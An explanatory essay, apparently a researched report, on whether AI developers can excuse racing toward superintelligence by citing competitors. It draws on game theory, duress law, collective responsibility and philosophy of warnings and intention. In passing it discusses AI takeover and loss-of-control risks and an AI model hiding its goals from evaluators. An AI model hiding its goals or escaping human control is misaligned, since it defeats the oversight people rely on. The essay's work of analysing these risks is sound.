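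This excuse implies that the company would behave differently if the pressure went away, which is something outsiders can partly check.

### Two games

People who think competition forces developers to race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each player prefers to stop if the other stops, and races only if the other seems likely to race.

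In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher explains how one set of assumptions can produce either game. Suppose two companies, A and B, are deciding whether to build superintelligence, and the outcomes have made-up values. If neither builds it, both get 0. A company that builds it safely gets 10, and its rival loses 10. If the winner loses control of its AI, both companies lose 90 in the catastrophe. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

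With a 5% chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 95% of 10 minus 5% of 90, which is 5. The full table, with A's payoff first, is:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B stops, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by stopping. If B races, A loses 4.5 by racing and 14 by stopping. So A races either way, and so does B.

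Now raise the chance of catastrophe to 20% and change nothing else:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

This is an assurance game. If B stops, A does better to stop too, because it would lose 10 by racing alone. If B races, A still loses less by racing than by stopping, so two companies that distrust each other can end up in a race that neither wants.

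The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the chance of catastrophe passes W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe. In this example, the threshold is 10 / 100, or 10%. If catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1%. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a similar result for two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from speeding up exceeds the shared expected harm from the added risk, and a coordination game if it doesn't.

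A company that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can therefore consistently claim to be in a prisoner's dilemma. That claim is harder to defend for a company that sincerely issues grave warnings. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more for an AI takeover. If they also think that losing control would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, then on these assumptions they are in an assurance game.

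They could avoid this conclusion if they valued winning enormously. As one commenter on the post pointed out, superintelligence could allow an individual to live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who thought winning was as good as catastrophe is bad would keep racing until the risk reached 50%. But an executive could hardly use that in public to excuse endangering other people.

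A company might also think it is much safer than its rivals. If A estimates its own risk at 5% and B's at 30%, racing alone is still worth 5 to A, so A would race even if B stopped. Careful developers may well believe something like this, but then they can't also say they would stop if everyone else did.

Even in the assurance game, stopping takes some trust. In the second table, A should stop if it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that B will. If the chance of catastrophe were 50%, that threshold would fall to 11%. The worse a race would be for both sides, the less certain each needs to be that the other will stop. This is why Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

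Even a company that cares only about profits may have reason to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such companies, both of which would lose their profits in a disaster. Each can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily, and the risk begins when the leading company gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, only racing is stable, and if it's moderate, either racing or pacing can be. If it's high, only pacing is stable, and a company with a lead will pause at some point even while its rival is still catching up. A leader that believes its own warnings may therefore have a selfish reason to pause first.

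People may not respond to danger this predictably. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more right away, but it added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions. The data didn't support the planned comparison between these risk levels. Unsafe choices seemed to come from early habits, the opponent's choices and the fear of falling behind. So developers who say they feel forced to race are probably telling the truth about the feeling, but that doesn't establish that they had to race.

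### How much the developer minds losing

A company's attitude to its rivals can create part of the pressure it complains about. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the original model of an AI race, in which several teams of varying ability choose how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how many precautions the winner skipped. Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

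If the teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity, and *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. With *μ* at 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

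A developer who says that the race forces it to cut corners is therefore partly describing how much it minds losing. Under the model, it has little reason to cut corners if it would be almost as happy to see a careful rival succeed. OpenAI promised to act on this idea in its 2018 Charter, which committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building human-level AI first.

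### Would a court call it duress?

Criminal law has long had rules about when pressure excuses people. Building AI isn't a crime, so those rules are only an analogy, but they reflect a lot of thought about which pressures a person ought to resist.

Pressure has to be severe to excuse someone. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, excuses people who act under a threat of unlawful force that "a person of reasonable firmness" couldn't have resisted (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Excuse*). English courts require a threat of death or serious injury. A developer that stopped might lose its customers, its staff and perhaps the whole business, but its executives would still be rich, and its competitors aren't threatening to hurt anyone.

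English law also refuses the defence of duress for murder and attempted murder, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018). Developers don't intend to kill anyone, so manslaughter is a closer comparison, and duress can excuse that. Still, it seems right that people should put up with more to avoid causing a greater harm. The prospect of bankruptcy might partly excuse someone for falsifying accounts but not for risking millions of lives.

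The defence of duress also fails if the defendant could have avoided the threat in some other way, such as by reporting it to the police, according to a model jury direction from the Judicial Commission of New South Wales. For a developer, the equivalent of going to the police is asking the government for rules that would bind its rivals too. A company that says competition leaves it no choice, and then lobbies against such rules, is rejecting a way to escape that pressure.

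Courts also ask whether defendants put themselves in danger of coercion. In *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), the House of Lords considered the case of a man who said that a violent drug dealer had forced him to commit a burglary. According to a summary of the ruling by the LCCSA, an association of London defence lawyers, defendants lose the defence of duress if they chose to associate with criminals and foresaw, or should have foreseen, the risk that someone would use threats of violence to compel them.

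AI developers foresaw the pressure from competitors. In its Charter, OpenAI worried about the final stage of development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). Altman wanted to start an AI project partly to develop advanced AI before Google did. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and must have expected to compete with it.

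A developer can reply that it joined the race to make it safer, as a negotiator might walk into a bank during a hostage-taking. If that's true, joining was justified. But a company that joins for this reason accepts pressure from competitors as part of the job, so it can't later cite that pressure as an excuse for dropping the precautions that justified joining.

Commercial pressure gives a company a weak excuse, though not always a worthless one. Some employees may have a better excuse. A junior engineer who would lose a visa by resigning, for example, has more to fear than the chief executive and much less power to change the company's course.

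### When the rival is a dictatorship

A stronger reply from developers is that they fear losing to an authoritarian state, not just losing market share. If China built superintelligence first and used it to dominate other countries, billions of people could lose their freedom permanently. That harm is easily severe enough to meet the first condition for duress.

Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example of how the reasoning for it might go. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it. If it doesn't build superintelligence, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it should build superintelligence.

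The LessWrong post quotes a related argument by the writer Hunter Ash. Countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash argues that building superintelligence and using it are the same act. A country that held back would have no way to retaliate, so Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

The post replies that the fear of losing never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, because a side can't lose to a rival that has stopped. But the fear does make stopping harder. If the penalty for losing is 50 instead of 10 in the second table, A should stop only if it thinks B is at least 71% likely to stop, up from 44%. So Ash is right that dealing with a dictatorship requires more trust, but wrong that both sides must expect a catastrophe.

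*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make the technology safe. In the harshest case, where the countries are level and the loser gets nothing, the paper's formulas imply that, with little uncertainty about the technology, a mutual pause becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about nine times, each country would do better to pause even if the other raced.

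They also describe a world that fits the developers' fears. In it, the leading country pauses, and the country behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake and worries less about losing control. Whether the real world is like this depends largely on how dangerous China's government thinks superintelligence is.

The reply also gives American companies a reason not to fall behind Chinese ones, but not a reason to race each other, since a law could slow them all while keeping some of their lead. It also assumes that the winner can protect its models from theft. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. If so, a company that races to beat a dictatorship might end up supplying it with advanced AI.

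Racing can also make the other country race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that in practice no rival is certain to race whatever happens, and they take no position on what a country should do if one were. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who can't bear to fall behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. A real threat from China would excuse some speed, but a developer that cites that threat should want to find out whether China would agree to slow down.

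### "I can't" and "we can't"

Suppose four strangers are standing beside a fallen tree that blocks a road to a hospital, and it would take all four to move it. Each can truthfully say that they can't move it alone, but it would be false to say that the group can't. If an ambulance arrives and nobody has suggested lifting together, it would be strange to say that none of them did anything wrong because none could have moved the tree alone.

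The philosopher Virginia Held discussed cases like this in a 1970 article, "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" In one, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building. They could save him together, but they can't agree on how, and he dies. Held thought that when any reasonable person can see what needs doing, even an unorganised group can be responsible for not doing it. When that isn't obvious, she thought, the group can still be responsible for not organising itself to decide.

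Frontier developers are much better placed to act together than Held's passers-by. There are only a dozen or so of them, their leaders know each other, and they've had years to talk. No one company can stop the development of superintelligence, but if they all stopped working on it, development would stop for at least as long as nobody else could afford to replace them. A chief executive who says "nobody can stop this" is taking something true of each company and inferring a much more doubtful claim about all of them together.

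An individual company's duty is to help make joint action possible. It has no duty to stop alone, just as one stranger has no duty to strain at the tree when he can't move it by himself. The company should say publicly what it would do if others did the same, help pay for ways to check that companies comply, and ask governments for any powers the companies lack. In the United States, for example, competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so they have a duty to ask for an exemption or for a law that imposes the same limits. If a company has done all this and its rivals still refuse to cooperate, it has a much better excuse than it had at the start.

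The group that has to act together includes Chinese developers, and no American company can organise them. This makes success less likely and moves much of the responsibility to governments. But American companies can still organise themselves, and it would be hard to persuade China to join an agreement that those companies hadn't made with each other.

### How the plea can mislead the people who make it

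A chief executive can sincerely blame pressure from competitors and still be wrong. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the way people do harm without feeling that they have broken their own moral standards. Two of the mechanisms he described closely fit this excuse. In displacement of responsibility, people see their actions as the result of someone else's orders or of circumstances. In diffusion of responsibility, so many people share in an action that none of them feels it is theirs.

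In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues asked students to punish other people's bad decisions with electric shocks, which weren't real. Some students believed they alone set the strength of the shock. Others believed the strength would be the average of the levels chosen by three people, and these students chose stronger shocks.

People at an AI company can easily shift responsibility to others or see it as divided among many people. Executives can hold rivals, investors and China responsible. Researchers can hold the executives responsible, and each researcher works on only a small part of a model. Someone who believes that others make the decision has less reason to look for an alternative, and so can keep believing this even when an alternative exists.

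Bandura's account can't show that a particular developer is fooling itself, since a company that really had no choice would say the same things. But it does mean that a company's sincerity is poor evidence that it has no choice, and that its actions are a better guide.

### What a constrained company would do

If a company really would prefer to stop but can't afford to, one would expect it to do at least three things.

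First, the company would promise to stop if its rivals did. In an assurance game, the company loses nothing by promising this, because its first choice is for them all to stop together. But a company that expects its rivals to refuse can make the same promise without meaning it, so the promise should specify which rivals have to stop, for how long, and who decides whether they have.

It would also support rules that bind everyone, including itself. This test works in both games, because both companies do better if both stop than if both race. They need a binding rule even more in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would be tempted to break a promise to stop. A company can still reasonably oppose a badly written law, or one that would let foreign rivals overtake it. Support isn't conclusive either, since a company that is ahead benefits from a rule that freezes the current rankings.

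Finally, it would let outsiders check whether companies had slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their latest models, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. The results differ partly because the teams in Armstrong's model choose their precautions only once, so they can't react to a rival that breaks an agreement. Having inspectors confirm that a company had slowed down, without revealing how good its models were, might provide the benefit of openness without much of the danger.

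Anthropic does fairly well on these tests. It has said it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did, proposed a law that would bind it too, and let in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies to do the same. But Amodei thinks stopping altogether would be undesirable. Pressure from rivals can excuse only what a company would give up if the pressure disappeared, so it may excuse some of Anthropic's speed, but not its decision to build very powerful AI.

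OpenAI's record is more mixed. It has said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported. But there is still no one to enforce the limits it proposes. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the largest developers, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it has also cited the race with China to argue against rules on copyrighted material, which have little to do with catastrophe.

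Umoh reports in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that Altman suggested in September 2026 that the leading companies were discussing collective action. Private talks are a start, but outsiders can't hold a company to anything it agrees to in them. Musk supported SB 1047, which counts in his favour, but his praise for Amodei's September essay didn't commit his own company to anything.

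## How does calling AI unstoppable change what a warning means?

People give warnings so that others can do something about a danger. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives the example of someone who shouts "Watch out!" because a bull is about to charge. The shout works only if the person in the bull's path hears it, takes it as a warning, and has time to get out of the way.

A warning can help even when nobody can prevent the danger. Forecasters can't stop a hurricane, but people who hear the forecast can board up their windows or leave town. A developer who warns that AI will take over most office work can also help people prepare. But if a superintelligence would kill everyone, only preventing it would save anyone, so a developer who warns of this and adds that nobody can prevent it leaves people with nothing useful to do.

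Few developers say that disaster is inevitable. Amodei, for example, has held that nobody can stop AI but that people can still make it safe. His audience can therefore still do a lot, as long as they don't take him to mean that disaster is unstoppable too.

### The same words from different people

The handout also gives the example of someone shouting "One more step, and you are dead!" This is a warning if the speaker has seen a loose rock overhead, but a threat if the speaker is pointing a gun.

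The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to work out the difference in a 1969 essay, "Coercion". One of his examples is an employer who announces, before the workers vote on whether to have a union, that the factory will close if the union wins. For Nozick, it matters why the employer would close it:

- If the employer would rather stay open, and commits to closing only to frighten the workers, the announcement is a threat.
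- If the employer really would prefer to close a unionised factory, and is just letting the workers know, it's a warning.
- If the employer would close the factory anyway but announces this to influence the vote, it's harder to classify. Nozick leaned towards calling it a warning, because the employer didn't decide to close the factory in order to make the union less attractive.

Even an honest employer's warning differs from a warning about a loose rock, because workers can ask the employer to reconsider. Similarly, when a company warns people about something it is going to do itself, they can reasonably ask it not to. It would make no sense to ask that of a weather forecaster, who doesn't control the weather.

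Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, drew a related distinction between predicting something and expressing an intention to do it. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" is probably making a prediction, but could be planning to fail, perhaps to annoy their parents. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* explains that grammar can't separate the two, because people can use the same sentence for either. Anscombe looked at how the speaker would justify the statement. A prediction rests on evidence, such as bad marks in the practice papers, while an intention rests on reasons for acting. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* turns this into a test of whether speakers have expressed an intention: they have if it makes sense to ask for their reasons for doing the thing.

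An independent forecaster who predicts that superintelligence will be built this decade will, if asked why, cite chips, investment and how fast the models are improving. The head of a frontier developer could give the same answer, and it might be correct. But one can also ask the head of the company why they are building it, and trends in chip production don't answer that.

A developer who says "we're building this, and it could kill everyone" is expressing an intention to build AI and predicting what might come of it. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into a house, knowing the water is poisoned. If he says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job, then on her account he doesn't intend to poison the people inside, though he knows he's doing it. AI developers do care whether people die, and they don't intend a catastrophe either. But like the man at the pump, they still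 have to explain why they continue.

### How to take a developer's warning

Suppose the head of a large AI company says, "Superintelligence is coming, and it could kill everyone." This could mean several things.

Calling AI unstoppable is a forecast if the speaker is estimating what other people will do, and would give much the same estimate if their own company closed tomorrow. A small startup could easily mean it that way, but OpenAI or Anthropic can do so only about the part of AI development that doesn't depend on them.

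The speaker might instead be announcing a plan, as Altman and Brockman did in November 2026 when they wrote that it was imperative to continue building smarter AI. Evidence can't establish such an announcement the way it can establish a forecast. Anscombe thought an expression of intention can be false either because the speaker is lying about the intention or because they don't carry it out.

When an AI developer's employee warns about AI, the warning can also be an admission about the developer's own work. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people want), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence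 and is "not clearly on track" to find one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* took this as evidence of a trap in which everyone sees the risk but nobody thinks they can stop alone.

Hubinger's reply was remarkably frank, but it wasn't quite a confession, because he didn't admit to doing anything wrong. He added that Anthropic "is trying its best". It would have been a confession if he had written that Anthropic shouldn't be building these systems at all.

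If the speaker wants someone to step in, the warning is a plea for restraint. A speaker who makes that plea sincerely should say who ought to act and how, and should be willing to accept the same restraint. Amodei met most of this standard in September when he asked governments and rival companies to help slow the field down. When Altman worried in November that AI was moving too fast, Landymore (2026) joked in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that it was a pity nobody was in a position to slow it down. The joke is fair about OpenAI's own speed, but a company under competitive pressure can want a rule that it wouldn't follow alone, and OpenAI had already paused some training that autumn.

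Some people took the warnings from Anthropic's staff as a threat. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, argued that the staff were publicly admitting to building something they considered a weapon of mass destruction. On Nozick's account the warnings weren't a threat, because nobody at Anthropic demanded anything or offered to spare people who obeyed. Newport also wrote that the staff had declared they had no interest in stopping, but the posts he quoted contain no such declaration.

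Newport's stronger point is that the companies could stop work on the riskiest systems, by which he means AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thinks stopping would cost them almost no revenue, though he gives no figures. If he's right, the companies could remove much of the danger they're warning about without waiting for anyone else.

Altman came closer to a threat in May 2023, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. His first statement closely resembles that of Nozick's employer, and whether it was a threat or a warning depends on whether OpenAI would have left anyway.

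The label matters because threats and misleading warnings wrong people in different ways. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that bluffing about doing harm is likely to be a different and worse wrong than deliberately giving a false warning about harm from another source. A plausible reason is that the person making the threat claims power over the victim. A company that can endanger everyone has that sort of power even if it never demands anything, which may be why Newport thought "threatened" was the right word.

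### Can a company predict its own choices?

A developer might reply that it can predict its own behaviour as well as anyone else's, because it knows that its investors, staff and ambitions all push it towards building more powerful AI. Philosophers disagree about whether people can treat their own future conduct as one more fact to predict.

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre used the term "bad faith" for self-deception that lets people avoid facing their own freedom, often by treating themselves as things. One of his examples is a woman whose companion takes her hand on a first date. She doesn't want to decide whether to encourage him, so she leaves her hand in his as if it were an object unconnected to her. An executive who talks about the company's next model as something that's going to happen is treating the company's work in a somewhat similar way, as if the company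 had no choice about it.

Sartre also described a gambler who has sincerely resolved to quit. Near the table, he finds that yesterday's resolution can't stop him and that he has to decide again. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), used this example to distinguish two standpoints. From the theoretical standpoint, the gambler asks what he will do and looks at his terrible record. From the deliberative standpoint, he asks what to do and looks at the reasons for and against gambling.

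Moran thinks answering the first question doesn't settle the second. If the gambler concludes from his record that he's going to gamble, and therefore sits down at the table, he has given up deciding rather than found out something about himself. But he'd also be fooling himself if he ignored his record and treated his resolution as a guarantee.

AI developers can make either mistake. Amodei can study Anthropic's budget to predict whether it will train a stronger model next year, but he's one of the people who decide whether it does. The opposite mistake would be to rely too much on his promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to think that safe AI was impossible. Anthropic dropped an earlier promise of this kind in February 2026, and anyone relying on the new one, including Amodei, should take that into account.

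People and companies can predict their own behaviour in good faith. A gambler who expects to relapse can leave his wallet at home. A company that expects to be tempted to skip safety tests can, as Anthropic has done, invite outside inspectors who would notice. The prediction becomes an excuse when the company uses it only to explain why it gave in.

### Forecasting a group you belong to

When a large AI company forecasts what the industry will do, it is partly predicting other people and partly deciding for itself. To use made-up numbers, suppose a company thinks there's a 95% chance that somebody will build superintelligence by 2032 if it carries on, and an 80% chance if it stops. (The second figure should include any effect that its stopping would have on rivals.)

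The company can honestly give 80% as a forecast, because the chance is at least that high whatever it decides. Its decision to continue adds the other 15 percentage points. If it tells the public only that the chance is 95%, it presents its own decision as something it can't control. It could instead say, "The chance is 80% even if we stop. We aren't going to stop, so it's 95%."

The two figures would be almost the same for a small startup but very far apart for the dozen or so leading companies together, since hardly anyone else could build superintelligence by 2032. So the more of the industry a speaker represents, the more the forecast depends on the speaker's own decisions.

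### Professor Procrastinate

In a 1986 article, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined an editor asking a Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He's the best person for the job, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he'll keep putting it off and never write it, even though nothing would prevent him from doing so. That would be the worst outcome, because if he declines, someone less qualified will write a decent review.

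Jackson and Pargetter thought he ought to decline. This view is called actualism, because it is based on what he would actually do. Possibilists think he ought to accept, since he's able to accept and then write the review, and his laziness is no excuse.

A company that builds AI to make it safer is in a similar position. The best outcome is that it takes part and stays careful (worth 10, say), the worst is that it takes part and cuts corners (−20), and staying out is somewhere in between (0). If *q* is the chance that the company stays careful, taking part is worth 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*), or 30*q* − 20, so the company should take part only if *q* is above two thirds.

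Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", though he added that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. If Anthropic would eventually cut corners under that pressure, an actualist would tell it to stay out of the race, while a possibilist would tell it to take part without cutting corners. Neither would accept inevitability as an excuse for taking part and cutting corners.

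Awkwardly, actualism seems to let unreliable people out of their duties. The professor escapes writing the review because he's lazy, and a company could refuse to sign an agreement to slow down because it knows it would cheat. But Jackson and Pargetter still thought that the professor ought to accept and write the review. His duty to decline comes from his own laziness, so it does him no credit.

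### Promising against the evidence

A company's promise to stop might seem dishonest, given how companies usually behave when a lot of money is at stake. Berislav Marušić's *Evidence and Agency* (2015) considers this sort of problem. Couples promise to stay together for life although they know that many marriages end in divorce, and smokers resolve to quit although most attempts fail. If people must base their beliefs on the statistics, it's hard to see how these couples and smokers can be sincere.

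Marušić answers that when an action is within our power, even if it's very difficult, we can settle whether we'll do it by considering our reasons for doing it. We may then rationally believe we'll succeed, even if an observer who went only by the statistics would doubt it.

If he's right, a developer can sincerely promise to stop at some level of danger, and it can't justify refusing by pointing out that companies like it never stop. It doesn't control its rivals, so it can't make that promise for them and should judge what they will do by the evidence.

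Many philosophers reject this and think people should believe what the evidence supports, even about themselves. On their view, the honest promise may be "we'll try to stop". A company can still strengthen the evidence that it will stop, for example by giving outsiders the authority to halt a training run.

Companies also differ from Marušić's smokers because several people run them. A chief executive who promises to stop could be outvoted or replaced, and so has some reason to predict what colleagues will do. Executives with a lot of control have less reason to do this. The possibility of being outvoted or replaced is also a reason to put the promise in writing, so that a successor can't quietly drop it.

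### Why would anyone rush to build it?

In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he couldn't see why people would "rush to build that future" if they think AI will take most jobs and leave humanity largely irrelevant. His essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, called for everyone to have access to superintelligence. His question applies to developers who warn about AI, and it is even harder to answer for those who think AI could kill everyone.

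AI developers may not believe their own warnings. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published his January essay, and that investors like to hear that a technology is the most consequential in history. But people with less to sell seem just as worried. Coxon wrote that executives soften their language for the press and express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones. The commercial benefit may explain why companies are comfortable publishing warnings, but it doesn't show that the warnings are insincere.

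The New Republic's article treats the claim that AI is inevitable as marketing when developers make it, but also makes the claim itself. It argues that even if the people building AI wanted to stop, "the system cannot allow it", because staff would leave, investors would sue and China would continue regardless.

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as quoted in Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*. He thought people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to do it themselves. That belief relies on the replaceability argument. He told Axios that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead.

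Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. The strategy does depend on that belief, but Amodei could still have good grounds for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, but he doubts that the same approach will be enough for superintelligence, which is the case that matters here.

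Zuckerberg's question can also be put to Meta. In July, he had made the arrival claim himself, writing that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it", according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). His rush to build superintelligence is consistent with his expectation that it will be good for people if everyone has it. But he also lists keeping control of it among the risks, and in November his own chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded much gloomier, finding it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than people (Giella, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, 2026).

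Wang also criticised the "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable. If asked about Meta's role, he would presumably point to its safety work, as he did that day, and to Zuckerberg's call for companies to spend most of their computing power on serving customers rather than on recursive self-improvement. This is close to Amodei's answer that it depends on how AI is built.

### An honest way to do both

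A developer can build AI and warn about it without contradicting itself. It could say:

> Our rivals will build this whether or not we do. We've decided to build it too, because we think we can make it safer. It could still kill you, and we want a law that would slow all of us down.

This statement combines a forecast about other people, a decision, a warning and a request, and someone could sincerely mean all of them. The forecast might be wrong or the decision bad, but listeners can argue about each part separately.

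Saying nothing would be much worse than giving a vague or self-serving warning. Tobacco companies spent decades denying dangers that their own scientists knew about, and people who might have quit kept smoking. If developers think their work could kill everyone, the public needs to know. Critics who treat every warning as hype or a threat give companies a reason to keep their fears private.

Even a badly worded warning gives readers useful information. When Amodei wrote in January that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", readers learned that someone with access to Anthropic's unreleased models expected something enormous soon. But he wrote as an onlooker might, so readers couldn't tell from the sentence whom to ask to stop or what Anthropic intended.

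Coxon's resignation statement was clearer about this. He named the two companies, described his own part in their work (three years on pretraining) and explained why he thought his colleagues carried on. He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He himself left the industry two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

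Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, and many readers didn't know what to do with it. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wrote that a friend, an arts reporter, had asked for thoughts "on the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini complained that Coxon offered no documents, named no project that anyone could shut down and proposed no legislation. The first two complaints are fair. The third is a little harsh, because Coxon wrote that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". But he addressed his main appeal to AI researchers, who were a small share of his readers.

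Coxon's resignation changed the nature of his statements about Anthropic. While he worked there, "Anthropic will keep racing" was partly a statement about what he was going to do. Now it's a well-informed prediction about what other people will do. Having left, he can also no longer refuse to start a training run.

Amodei's November essay comes closer to a warning of this kind than anything else from a serving chief executive. He wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers being prepared, or forced, to "hold it back when something looks wrong", and he accepted that Anthropic speeds up the field when it's ahead. He also conceded in a footnote that careful practices can spread from a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. Readers can therefore ask him why Anthropic needs to be in front.

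His condition for stopping is much less specific. He didn't say what evidence would convince Anthropic that nobody can build AI safely, or who would decide. OpenAI's promise never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control omits the same details. Outsiders could check a condition such as "We'll stop training if our outside evaluators find that a model has been hiding its goals from us, and we won't start again until they agree that we've fixed it." People could then ask the evaluators whether they had found such a model and whether the problem had been fixed.
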